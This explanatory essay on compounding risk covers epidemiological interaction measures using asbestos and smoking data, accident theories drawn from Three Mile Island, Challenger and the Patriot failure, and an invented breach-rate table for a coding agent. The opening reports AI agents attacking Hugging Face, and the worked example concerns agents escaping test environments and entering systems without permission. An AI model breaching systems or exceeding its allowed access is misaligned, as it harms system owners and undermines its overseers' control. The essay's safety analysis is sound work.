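# Compounding risk in AI systems: when interacting factors call for a review of the whole

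## When do risks compound rather than add?

Risks compound when two or more conditions together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Epidemiologists have studied this for decades under the name "interaction", and safety engineers know it from accidents in which no single part failed badly. It matters when AI developers decide whether a system is safe enough to use, because much of their testing covers one thing at a time, such as how good a model is at hacking or how often a filter catches a dangerous request. A system can pass every such test and still be dangerous as a whole. This became a practical concern in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

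"Compounding" is also an easy word to misuse. When two bad conditions occur together, their effects may only add up, or one condition may cause all the damage. Finding out requires measuring their combined effect and, less obviously, choosing how to calculate whether the risks compound.

### The pieces of an AI system

An AI model is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A developer sets the model's internal numbers by training it on data. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions over many steps. A coding agent, for instance, might read a bug report, search the program, edit a file, run the tests, and start again if they fail.

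A model becomes an agent mostly through its harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and limits. Because the harness determines how long the agent may work, which commands it can run and whether it can reach the internet, the same model can be harmless in one harness and dangerous in another.

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. Some safeguards are models, such as a classifier that scans requests for signs of misuse. Others are ordinary infrastructure, such as a network rule that blocks outgoing connections. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss. For example, it is a hazard for an agent to hold a password it should not have, even if it never uses it. The resulting loss could be stolen data or a broken service.

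A component check tests or approves one part, capability, safeguard or risk category while holding the others fixed or ignoring them. A system-level review assesses the parts together, along with their connections, operators and setting.

A risk measured with other factors held fixed may change when they do. For example, a tester who measures how often an agent breaks out of its test environment has to give the agent a time limit, and the result applies only to that limit. If somebody later triples the limit, the result on file is still true of the old setup, but it no longer describes the system in use.

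The longer time limit could be called an accelerant, meaning a condition that raises the likelihood, speed or severity of harm from another hazard. The word comes from fire investigation, where it means a substance such as petrol that makes a fire catch or spread faster. It has no settled technical definition in AI safety. Extra hours do no damage by themselves, but they give an agent with a stray password more chances to find the system where that password works.

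Epidemiology has two older terms for related ideas. A risk factor is anything associated with a higher probability of the harm, and it can act alone. An effect modifier is a condition that changes how much difference another factor makes. Knol and VanderWeele (2012), in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*, distinguish effect modification from interaction by which factors the analyst imagines intervening on. In effect modification, the analyst imagines intervening on one exposure and compares the result across groups that differ in another factor, while in interaction the analyst imagines intervening on both. A developer who can cut off an agent's network access but cannot control how long customers let it run has a question about effect modification. If the developer controls both settings, the question is about interaction. The calculations are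 much the same, but a claim of interaction needs good causal evidence about both factors.

An accelerant is closer to an effect modifier than to a plain risk factor, but it covers speed and severity as well as probability. This matters because a fault that spreads in seconds may be no more likely than a slow one but far worse if nobody has time to step in. The term is also vaguer. People can call something an accelerant without measuring anything, whereas anyone who claims effect modification has to name a scale of measurement, as the asbestos figures below show.

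### Coincidence, amplification, cascade and common cause

Suppose a company finds in its incident log that its agents' break-outs cluster in runs with both a long time limit and open network access. The two factors may make each other worse, but the pattern has several other possible explanations.

Factors may appear to compound when they merely occur together. For example, engineers who ask for long runs may also ask for network access, because ambitious projects need both. Network access might then cause all the harm while the long time limit contributes nothing, or each might add its own share without making the other more harmful. Nobody can tell whether the factors compound from a log that has hardly any runs with only one of them.

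Amplification is a stronger claim, that one factor increases the harm the other does. Tobacco smoke and asbestos are a physical example, because each in effect raises the dose of the other. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Klebe, Leigh and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence that asbestos fibres help some of the best-known carcinogens in cigarette smoke enter the cells lining the lung. Smoke in turn makes the fibres bind more readily to those cells and makes it harder for the airways to clear the fibres.

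In a cascade, one failure causes the next. For example, a configuration mistake exposes a password, an intruder uses it to enter a billing system, and the billing system fails and takes down the customer website. Preventing any one of these failures also prevents the ones that follow from it. In amplification, one factor makes another more harmful without causing it. Asbestos exposure does not cause people to smoke, but together the two raise the risk of lung cancer by more than the sum of their separate effects.

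A common-cause failure occurs when several parts or safeguards fail at once because of something they share. For example, two monitors on the same server both stop working when the server loses power. Neither failure causes the other, but anyone who multiplied the monitors' separate failure rates would badly underestimate the chance of losing both.

These patterns can occur in the same accident, and people distinguish them mainly because they need different repairs. If two factors amplify each other, removing either one helps a great deal, so the company can choose whichever is cheaper to remove. If they merely coincide, the company may remove the harmless one and gain nothing. If two monitors run on the same server, adding a third there doesn't protect against a power supply failure, which would disable all three.

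### How epidemiologists measure it

Testing for amplification takes four numbers. Let p00 be the probability of harm with neither factor present, p10 the probability with only factor A, p01 the probability with only factor B, and p11 the probability with both. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, start from the obvious comparison, which sets the increase from both factors together against the sum of the two separate increases:

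(p11 − p00) − [(p10 − p00) + (p01 − p00)] = p11 − p10 − p01 + p00

The interaction on the additive scale is the joint effect of two factors minus the sum of their separate effects. If it is positive, the joint effect is larger than the sum and is called "super-additive". If it is zero, the effects add. If it is negative, the joint effect is smaller than the sum.

Many studies report risks only as multiples of the baseline. Dividing the whole expression by p00 gives a version for them, the relative excess risk due to interaction:

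RERI = RR11 − RR10 − RR01 + 1

Here RR11 is the risk with both factors present divided by the baseline risk, and RR10 and RR01 are the same ratio for each factor alone. The formula adds 1 because each ratio includes the baseline, which equals 1 on this scale, and subtracting two ratios from the third removes the baseline one time too many.

The relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) always has the same sign as the additive interaction, but its size can mislead. In an example from VanderWeele and Knol, two factors together cause 2 more cases per 100 people than their separate effects explain, in both men and women. Yet the RERI is 1 for the men and 2 for the women, only because the women's baseline risk is half the men's. *Estimating additive interaction in 2-stage individual participant data meta-analysis* notes that multiplying RERI by the baseline risk gives a quantity that can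 be compared across groups.

### Asbestos and smoking

The classic figures come from *Asbestos Exposure, Cigarette Smoking and Death Rates* (Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman, 1979), which compared asbestos insulation workers with more than 73,000 other men from an American Cancer Society study, chosen for similar schooling and for work involving dust, fumes or the like. A Virginia Commonwealth University teaching page carries the results as *JAMA* reprinted them in 1984. The rates are age-adjusted lung cancer deaths per 100,000 man-years.

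| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| No history of smoking | 11 | 58 |
| History of smoking | 123 | 602 |

Asbestos alone adds 47 lung cancer deaths to the baseline of 11, and smoking alone adds 112. If the effects simply added, the death rate for men with both exposures would be 11 + 47 + 112 = 170, but it was 602. The other 432 deaths, about 72% of the total for that group, come from the combination. In the table, the ratios to the baseline are 5.2 for asbestos alone, 10.9 for smoking alone and 53.2 for both. These give a RERI of 53.2 − 5.2 − 10.9 + 1 = 38.1, far above the 0 that simple addition would give.

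Multiplying the two separate ratios, 5.2 and 10.9, gives 56.7, a little above the observed joint ratio of 53.2. On the multiplicative scale, "no interaction" means that the joint ratio equals this product. The observed ratio is 0.94 times the product, so the interaction on this scale is very small and negative.

The relative and absolute calculations are both correct. Asbestos multiplied the death rate by about 5.2 in men who had never smoked and by about 4.9 in men who had, so its relative effect was similar in both groups. In absolute terms, it added 47 deaths per 100,000 among the non-smokers and 479 among the smokers.

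VanderWeele and Knol point out that if two factors both have an effect, a pair that shows no interaction on the additive scale must show it on the multiplicative scale, and vice versa. They illustrate this with made-up risks. When the risk is 2% at baseline, 5% and 7% with each factor alone, and 10% with both, the effects add exactly, but the joint risk ratio is only 0.57 times the product of the two individual ratios. When the risks are 2%, 4%, 5% and 10%, the effects multiply exactly, but the joint risk is 3 percentage points higher than it would be if the effects added. Saying that two risks "interact" therefore tells the reader very little unless the scale is also given.

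The additive and multiplicative scales have some connection to mechanism. Ngamwong, Tangamornsuksan and colleagues (2015), in *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, observe that causes which work independently tend to produce effects that add, and that a multiplicative pattern can arise when the harm needs two or more processes in series. As a rough analogy, suppose one careless habit leaves a house's front door open and another leaves the back door open. The chances of a burglary roughly add, so long as both are small. If a burglar must instead get through a gate and then a door, and each habit makes him five times as likely to get through one of them, the increases multiply, and he is twenty-five times as likely to get in. Inferring the mechanism from the statistics requires caution, since different mechanisms can produce the same four numbers.

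The additive scale is usually the one that matters for decisions. VanderWeele and Knol illustrate this with a drug in short supply. With the same four percentages as before, now used as chances of a cure, the drug raises the chance from 2% to 5% in people without a certain gene and from 4% to 10% in people with it. A hundred doses therefore cure three extra people without the gene or six extra people with it. The drug multiplies the chance of a cure by 2.5 in both groups, so the ratios give no reason to prefer either, but the differences make the choice obvious. The same reasoning applies to harm. Using asbestos and smoking figures that Hilt and colleagues published in 1986, VanderWeele and Knol note that removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, although going by the ratios would mean starting with non-smokers.

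An inherited clotting mutation called factor V Leiden raises the baseline risk of a blood clot about sevenfold. The multiplicative interaction between the mutation and oral contraceptives is close to nil, which means the pill multiplies the risk by about the same factor whether or not a woman has the mutation. The mutation still matters to her decision about the pill, because multiplying a risk that is already seven times higher produces a far larger increase in clots.

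Thompson and Zhao (2020), in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction*, quote the STROBE statement, a widely used reporting guideline for observational studies, as finding a consensus in favour of the additive scale for public health and clinical decisions. Yet VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals in which 61% examined interaction or effect modification in some form, but only one reported an additive measure. VanderWeele and Knol suspect this is because standard software produces the multiplicative measure automatically, while the additive one takes extra work. They recommend reporting both.

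### What later studies found

The 1979 figures are famous partly because they are so extreme, and later studies have mostly found less extreme ones. In *Asbestos, asbestosis, smoking, and lung cancer*, Markowitz and colleagues (2013) used death records from 1981 to 2008 to follow 2,377 North American insulators and 54,243 blue-collar men without asbestos exposure. They also used chest X-rays to separate the insulators who had asbestosis, lung scarring caused by asbestos, from those who did not.

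Nearly all of the compounding between asbestos and smoking occurred in the men with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Among insulators without asbestosis, the joint effect of the two exposures was 14.4 times the baseline rate, close to the 12.9 that addition predicts. Among those with asbestosis, it was 36.8 times the baseline, against a predicted 16.7. For all the insulators together, The ASCO Post's *Asbestos Exposure, Asbestosis, and Smoking Combined Greatly Increase Lung Cancer Risk* gives a ratio of 5.2 for asbestos in non-smokers and more than 28 for asbestos with smoking. Someone who saw only that pooled result would conclude that the two exposures compound strongly in insulators generally.

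Ngamwong and colleagues pooled 17 studies, including the Markowitz cohort but not the 1979 figures. In the ten case-control studies, which start with patients and look back at their exposures, the joint effect was above the sum and close to the product. In the seven cohort studies, which follow people forward in time, it was only slightly above the sum and about half the product. The table lists the findings as multiples of the baseline. Its columns for adding and multiplying are calculated from the single-factor ratios.

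| Study | Asbestos alone | Smoking alone | Both, if effects add | Both, observed | Both, if effects multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | 5.2 | 10.9 | 15.1 | 53.2 | 56.7 |
| Hilt's data, in VanderWeele and Knol | 6.1 | 8.6 | 13.7 | 40.9 | 52.6 |
| Markowitz and colleagues, no asbestosis | 3.6 | 10.3 | 12.9 | 14.4 | 37.1 |
| Markowitz and colleagues, with asbestosis | 7.4 | 10.3 | 16.7 | 36.8 | 76.2 |
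| Ngamwong and colleagues, case-control studies | 1.7 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 8.7 | 9.6 |

Klebe and colleagues dispute the milder picture. They conclude that the data as a whole best fit a multiplicative model, and that the interaction does not require asbestosis. They cite a British study of asbestos workers, with 1,878 deaths, that found a multiplicative interaction, and a pooled analysis of 14 studies with 17,705 cases in which the men's figures did not depart from the multiplicative pattern. They read asbestosis mainly as a marker of heavy exposure. If they are right, Markowitz and colleagues may have found an interaction that grows with the dose of asbestos, with the scarring as a sign of the dose. The dispute affects which smokers can claim compensation for asbestos-related cancer, and the review by Klebe and colleagues proposes criteria for such claims.

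The disagreement is hard to settle because few people exposed to asbestos who never smoked get lung cancer, so the estimate for this group is the least certain in every study. For those without asbestosis, Markowitz and colleagues give a ratio of 3.6 with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 7.6, and across that range the predicted product goes from about 18 to about 78. Misrecording a few smokers as non-smokers can distort the estimate by a similar amount. Markowitz's team recorded smoking only once, at the start, and several of the studies that Ngamwong and colleagues pooled counted light smokers as non-smokers. Asbestos and smoking together usually seem to have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, but how much larger still seems unsettled after forty years and tens of thousands of cases. AI safety has far less data on any pair of factors.

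### A worked AI example

The figures in this example are invented. A company tests a coding agent and counts a run as a breach if the agent gets into a computer system it has no permission to use. The company varies two settings in the harness. The work budget (the time the agent may spend on a task) can be short or long, and network access can be closed or open.

| | Network closed | Network open |
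|---|---|---|
| Short work budget | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Long work budget | 0.5% | 6% |

The company allows at most 1% of runs to end in a breach. One team tests the long budget with the network closed, measures a breach rate of 0.5% and approves it. Another team tests open network access with a short budget, measures 0.6% and approves that. Both measurements are correct, but when the product team ships an agent with a long budget and open network access, 6% of its runs end in a breach.

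The company could not have predicted the observed rate of 6% by adding or multiplying the separate results. Adding the effects gives an expected rate for the pair of 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.0%, exactly on the limit. The long budget alone raises the rate to 5 times the baseline and the open network alone to 6 times, so multiplying them gives 30 times the baseline, or 3%, which is half the observed rate. The RERI is 60 − 5 − 6 + 1 = 50, and 50 times the baseline of 0.1% gives 5 percentage points of breaches that the two separate effects don't account for.

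If the true rate had been 3%, an analyst could have correctly reported no interaction on the multiplicative scale, because opening the network would have had the same relative effect under either budget. The rate would still have been three times the limit. The contraceptive example shows the same problem. Because this kind of safety limit is an absolute rate, analysts who work in ratios need to convert them back to rates before comparing them with the limit.

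One possible explanation is that a breach needs both a flaw to exploit, which takes time to find, and a route to the target, which takes a network connection. An agent with a long time budget but no network finds flaws that it mostly can't use to reach the target, while an agent with a network but a short budget usually runs out of time. The measured rate stays low in both cases because one obstacle remains.

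The same table also helps the company choose a repair. Closing the network would prevent about 55 breaches per 1,000 long runs, but only about 5 per 1,000 short runs. Shortening the budget and leaving the network open would work nearly as well, with a breach rate of 0.6%, so the company does not have to give up both features.

Even a company that measures its whole operation can miss the problem if it looks only at the average. If 5% of all runs have the long budget and the open network, and the other 95% have neither, the overall breach rate is about 0.4%, well under the limit. To see the problem, the company has to look at the 5% separately.

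Testing both factors together need not take more runs than testing either one alone, at least when the effect is this large. In 200 runs of each setting, the company should expect about one breach in each single-factor test and about twelve in the joint test. VanderWeele and Knol warn that detecting smaller interactions generally takes fairly large samples.

The interaction measures work best when each factor raises the risk, and *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* excludes protective factors altogether from its own version. A safeguard such as a monitor lowers the risk, so the analyst can reverse the coding, treating "monitor switched off" as the factor and asking how much worse that makes the other conditions. VanderWeele and Knol describe this remedy for preventive exposures in general.

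### When factors dampen each other

Two bad conditions do not necessarily make each other worse. If the long budget and the open network together produced breaches in 0.7% of runs in the invented table, instead of 6%, the additive interaction would be 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.3 percentage points. The pair would still be worse than either factor alone, but better than the 1.0% expected if their effects added. This could happen if both settings helped the agent exploit the same flaw, so that adding the second made little difference. One factor might also reverse the effect of another. An agent with an open network could download a missing piece of software by the permitted route, while an agent without one might spend its long budget looking for a way around the block. A company that assumed all bad conditions compound would forbid that combination for no benefit.

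A result for one setting of a factor doesn't carry over to other settings either. Work budgets are measured in minutes and hours, but the invented table has only "short" and "long". VanderWeele and Knol caution that, for exposures that vary by degree, the interaction can depend on which levels are compared and can even change sign. A company that finds no compounding between network access and a two-hour budget still has to test a twenty-hour budget. The insulators' chest X-rays suggest that other conditions matter too, since the combined effect of the same two exposures was roughly the sum of their separate effects in one group of men and well above it in another.

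Whether two risks compound also depends on the harm. Smoking and asbestos are a common textbook example of compounding because of their combined effect on lung cancer, but they do not compound for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs that asbestos also causes. According to *Asbestos and disease*, the risk of mesothelioma from asbestos is similar in smokers and non-smokers, in both relative and absolute terms, and Klebe and colleagues agree that tobacco plays no part in causing it.

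## What has accident research found about failures that interact?

Accident researchers rarely have the four numbers that epidemiologists use to test whether two factors amplify each other. Major accidents are too rare, and hardly anyone counts the plants that had the same faults without having an accident. Researchers do have accident investigations, some extremely detailed, and have used them to develop several rival theories since the early 1980s. The theories differ mainly on whether anyone could have foreseen the dangerous combination, and therefore on what to do about the next one.

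### Three Mile Island

The best-known theory of interacting failures began with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where one of two reactors partly melted on 28 March 1979. In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where the heat boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater. The steam drives a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer keeps the core's cooling water at the right pressure, and a relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure gets too high.

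At about 4 a.m. the main feedwater pumps at Three Mile Island stopped. The turbine shut down automatically, and the reactor followed within about 12 seconds. A reactor still gives off heat after it shuts down, so it needs cooling. Backup feedwater pumps started as designed, but the valves on their pipes were closed, so no water got through for eight minutes. Operators told the President's Commission on the accident that a maintenance tag had covered one of the indicator lights for those valves.

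Meanwhile the relief valve had opened to let off pressure, as it should, and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it as steam. A light in the control room showed only that the plant had sent the valve a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed.

Two minutes into the accident, an emergency system began pumping water into the reactor. The plant had no instrument for the water level around the core, so the operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, which was rising. Pockets of steam had formed elsewhere in the cooling system, so a full pressurizer no longer showed that the core was covered. The operators had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Later the main coolant pumps began to vibrate, and the operators switched those off too. The core started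 to overheat soon afterwards, nearly two hours after the first pump failure. The operators closed off the leaking valve roughly half an hour later.

More than half the core melted. The building around the reactor held, and the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports no detectable health effects from the small release of radioactivity. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors.)

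The organisational theorist Charles Perrow prepared a paper for the President's Commission and then published his own account, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). In it he used the phrase "negative synergy" to describe how the errors together did far more damage than each would have done alone. Epidemiologists would call that a super-additive interaction, though Perrow was describing one accident and not measuring a rate. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry on his theory, he counted four failures. Three had happened before, and the staff could easily have dealt with any of the four separately.

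### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984) turned this account into a general theory with two conditions. The first, interactive complexity, means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. A chemical plant, for example, may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one stage can cause trouble in a part of the plant that seems unrelated. On an assembly line, by contrast, a fault holds up the work after it, and the cause is easy to see.

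Tight coupling means that a process has so little slack that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. The steps can't be delayed, they have to happen in a fixed order, and there are no substitutes unless the designers provided some. At Three Mile Island, according to the chronology in the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), the pressure surge, the reactor shutdown and the failure of the relief valve happened in the first 15 seconds.

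Perrow sorted whole industries by these two conditions.

| | Mostly predictable interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities |

Perrow's argument needs both conditions. A university has many unexpected interactions, but if a dean makes a bad decision, somebody can delay or reverse it. When a dam fails, people understand the failure but can't stop it. In a nuclear plant, the operators may not understand the failure or have time to stop it.

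By "normal" Perrow meant that such accidents are inherent in the system. He expected them to be rare, because many small things have to go wrong in a particular combination. But he thought that better equipment and training could not eliminate them, and that adding safeguards could make matters worse. One of the four failures he identified at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device.

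Perrow saw a similar problem in management. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because there is no time for discussion and only the people at the top can see the whole system, but complex systems need local control, because only the people close to a strange fault have much chance of understanding it. An organisation can't easily have both. He therefore advised societies to abandon the systems with the greatest potential for catastrophe, scale them back sharply, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled. He mentioned Canadian reactors that were reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, but far less efficient.

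### Layers with holes

The British psychologist James Reason focused less on the kind of technology than on its defences. In the model he developed during the 1990s, an organisation protects itself with several layers, such as alarms, procedures, training and physical barriers. Each layer has holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every layer. Some holes are active failures, such as an operator turning off the wrong pump, while others are latent conditions, which may go unnoticed for years before they contribute to an accident.

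Three Mile Island had many latent conditions. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. Many instruments were out of calibration. When shifts changed, nobody systematically checked which valves were open. The plant's procedures required staff to shut a second valve behind the relief valve if the pipe leading from it exceeded a set temperature. The pipe had been running well above that temperature, but staff had not shut the valve. None of these conditions melted the core on its own, but each weakened a defence that the operators needed on the morning of the accident.

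The Swiss cheese picture can mislead because it suggests that holes appear at random, so that adding slices steadily reduces the risk. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) criticises the model for assuming random failure. That seems a little unfair to Reason, who traced latent conditions to decisions by designers and managers. But the picture does not show common-cause failures, in which a single cause, such as a cut in the maintenance budget, opens holes in several layers together.

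### Drift and the Challenger launch

Reason's model describes a system on the day of the accident. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, tried to explain how organisations reach that state. In a 1997 paper he described work as taking place inside three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes broke, the staff have more work than they can manage, or the system is unsafe. Managers push for lower costs, and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary, and nobody knows exactly where that boundary is until somebody crosses it. Each step is small and usually seems sensible to the people who take it. Sidney Dekker later called this process "drift into failure".

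The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-ring seals in a joint of one booster rocket failed to contain hot gas. Hot gas had also damaged seals on earlier flights, but those shuttles came home safely. Engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch, called this the "normalization of deviance".

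The morning of the launch was colder than that of any earlier flight, and rubber seals work poorly in the cold. A few engineers at the company that made the boosters warned against launching at temperatures below those the design allowed. According to Kroll and colleagues, pressure inside both the company and NASA kept those warnings from stopping the launch.

The Challenger accident involved compounding as well as drift. The earlier flights were evidence about damaged seals in milder weather, and the managers applied it to damaged seals in the cold. Vaughan found little deliberate rule-breaking. People mostly followed NASA's procedures, which allowed a known fault to gradually become routine. If she is right, stricter enforcement of those procedures would not have helped much.

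Drift is much easier to see after an accident. Organisations constantly relax their standards, and usually nothing happens. Perrow similarly complained that when investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, but no one looks at the plants that had both conditions and no accident. In terms of the table from the asbestos studies, the investigators have data for only one cell and are guessing the rest.

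### When every part does its job

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued that accidents can happen without the broken parts or human mistakes found in Perrow's and Reason's accounts. In her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), safety is a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a government agency, gives commands to a process and receives information back. The controller chooses its commands using its own model of the process's state. Accidents happen when the commands fail to keep the system within safe limits, often because the controller's model is wrong.

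Leveson's examples include the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in December 1999 as it approached the surface. The lander was supposed to slow its descent with engines and turn them off when sensors in its legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs high above the surface could jolt the sensors and produce a brief false signal. NASA's review concluded that the software had most probably stored this signal. When the software began checking for touchdown, about 40 metres above the ground, it would have found the stored signal and shut off the engines, and the lander would have fallen the rest of the way. Nobody could confirm this, because the spacecraft sent back no data during its descent, but tests showed that the sequence was possible.

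The sensors behaved as engineers knew they could, and the software met its written requirements, which did not require it to discard signals produced as the legs unfolded. Either part would have passed a test against its own specification. The flaw was in how the two parts interacted, and making either one more reliable would not have corrected it.

STAMP also explains Three Mile Island differently. The relief valve's indicator light showed that the valve had been commanded to close, not whether it had closed, so the operators ran the plant believing the valve was closed when it was open. The obvious fix is a sensor on the valve itself. Leveson used the same ideas to develop STPA, a method for finding such flaws before an accident.

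*High reliability organizations* (2019), a post on the blog Understanding Society, points out that Leveson addresses the same features of accidents as Perrow but is more confident that people can manage them. A weakness of her theory is that almost any accident looks like a failure of control once it has happened, so explaining past accidents is not much of a test. The harder test is whether engineers who use her approach find dangerous interactions before anyone gets hurt.

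### Can organisations run dangerous systems safely?

While Perrow was studying accidents, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and their colleagues were studying organisations that seemed to have very few, which they called "high-reliability organisations". They studied aircraft carriers, for example, where crews land jets on a short moving deck surrounded by fuel and weapons.

The researchers found several common habits. Staff report small anomalies and treat them as information about the state of the system. They practise for emergencies and investigate failures without looking first for someone to blame. The organisations also address Perrow's dilemma about control. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article in the Texas National Security Review, summarises this research as showing that authority can be central in some situations and local in others, and that leaders defer to whoever has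 the expertise.

There is some evidence that this works. Kroll and colleagues cite SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for assuring the quality of submarine hulls. By their account, the only vessel it covered that has since been lost in an accident is the USS Scorpion, and the Navy had cut safety-critical work from that submarine's overhaul to get it back to sea faster. They also describe Site Reliability Engineering, which large technology companies use to keep their services running. Engineers and executives agree in advance how much failure they will accept, and they delay new features when a service exceeds that limit. This is a useful precedent for AI companies because it comes from the same industry, but it depends on agreeing on an acceptable amount of downtime, which is much easier than agreeing on an acceptable number of disasters.

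Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other, using accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. He had expected more from high-reliability theory. Perrow reports that Sagan found it inadequate, and that Sagan saw training fail and lessons go unlearned because groups within the military protected their own interests. Sagan also argued that backup devices can do more harm than good.

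Neither side's evidence settles the question. The high-reliability researchers picked organisations with good records, so it is hard to know whether the habits they saw caused those records, or whether other organisations had the same habits and worse luck. Sagan relied heavily on near misses, which can support either theory, since what Perrow sees as a disaster that almost happened may be, to Weick, a disaster that somebody prevented.

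### How many accidents were really unforeseeable?

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins attacked Perrow's theory more directly, arguing that its two categories are too vague to test and that it explains very few accidents. Perrow's own writing supports both complaints. In the 1981 article he described the parts of vulnerable systems as "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'", as though these were one property, and only later separated them. He also classified few famous disasters as normal accidents.

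Perrow applied his theory more narrowly than some other writers have. *Normal Accidents* (2000), MIT Technology Review's note on the new edition of his book, says the Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and Exxon Valdez disasters bear out his warnings "perfectly". Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* covers the same four disasters and denies that any was truly a system accident, his term for a normal accident. He wrote that designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in all four. He thought that ordinary component failures, which people could prevent, were vastly more common than system accidents.

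In 1984, a chemical plant in Bhopal released toxic gas that killed somewhere between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The American government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential. None caused a disaster on that scale, because the other conditions were absent. Such a disaster also requires the right wind, people living nearby in houses that gas can enter, no warning, and a poor emergency response. Perrow found this kind of comparison missing from accident investigations. It suggests that removing one of several conditions can prevent most of the deaths.

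Even the accident at Three Mile Island may have been foreseeable. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. The core survived because the reactor was running at only 9% power and the operators closed off the valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, warned in a memo that at full power the core might well have been damaged. Separately, Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, described much the same sequence in a report that reached both the manufacturer and the NRC. No warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Perrow recounts that the memo ended up with a manager. When a colleague asked him about it at the water cooler, he said something like "it's okay, no problem" and left for a meeting, and the colleague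 wasn't sure which problem he meant.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island said that people should have expected such an accident after more than 400 reactor-years of operation in the United States, given the probability estimated in a 1974 government study.

Perrow knew about the warnings and thought they proved his case. Utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 event reports a year, and nobody could tell beforehand which ones would matter. An operator who had read the right memo would still have had to recall it during an emergency and recognise that this was the accident it described. This explains well enough why the warning got lost, but it does not show that the combination was unforeseeable, because at least two engineers had foreseen it. The remedy was not difficult either. Eight days after the accident, the NRC told plants with these reactors to keep the emergency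 water on until the cooling system met set conditions, and not to judge by the pressurizer level alone.

Kroll and colleagues argue more generally that people usually knew of the hazards behind a disaster and did not act. They call it a misconception that disasters are freak events caused by unforeseeable interactions. One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank. Its own stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it badly, but the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later after selling bonds at a loss. Kroll and colleagues blame incentives, constant hurry and a reluctance to hear bad news, and they see the same conditions in AI companies.

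Their evidence is a set of well-known cases, not a count, so "usually" is hard to check. Their view is also closer to Perrow's than it first appears. In the same article, under the heading "Safe Components Do Not Imply Safe Systems", they accept that unforeseen interactions between working parts can cause disasters, and give Chernobyl as an example. Elsewhere they use Chernobyl to show what happens when hurried officials ignore known design flaws. Both descriptions may be correct, because one department can know a hazard well while nobody knows how it interacts with another department's decisions.

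### A fix that arrived a day late

In 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot missile battery protecting the area never fired at it. The failure is a clear case of a known hazard. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, describes the cause.

The battery's computer lost a little precision each time it converted its clock reading into the form it needed for calculations, and the error grew as the system ran. After one hour it was 0.0034 seconds, and after 100 hours it was 0.34 seconds. The radar used the time to predict where in the sky to look next for its target. Against a Scud, that prediction was off by 55 metres after 8 hours and 687 metres after 100. After 20 hours the error reached about 137 metres, beyond which the system could no longer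 track the missile. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The Army had designed the Patriot to move often, run for a few hours at each site, and shoot at aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in place and faced missiles flying at 3,750 miles an hour. The shift is proportional to both the running time and the target's speed, so the two changes multiplied each other. With a window of the same size, the limit for an aircraft flying at 1,500 miles an hour would have been about 50 hours instead of 20.

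The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack:

| Date in February 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | Israeli data show the window shifting after 8 hours of running |
| 16 | The Army releases corrected software |
| 21 | A message warns crews about "very long run times", without giving a number |
| 25 | The Scud hits the barracks |
| 26 | The corrected software reaches Dhahran |

Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock, but nobody told the crews how often to do it. Officials assumed no crew would run a battery for so long, and did not work out the limit from the Israeli figures, although this needed only simple proportion.

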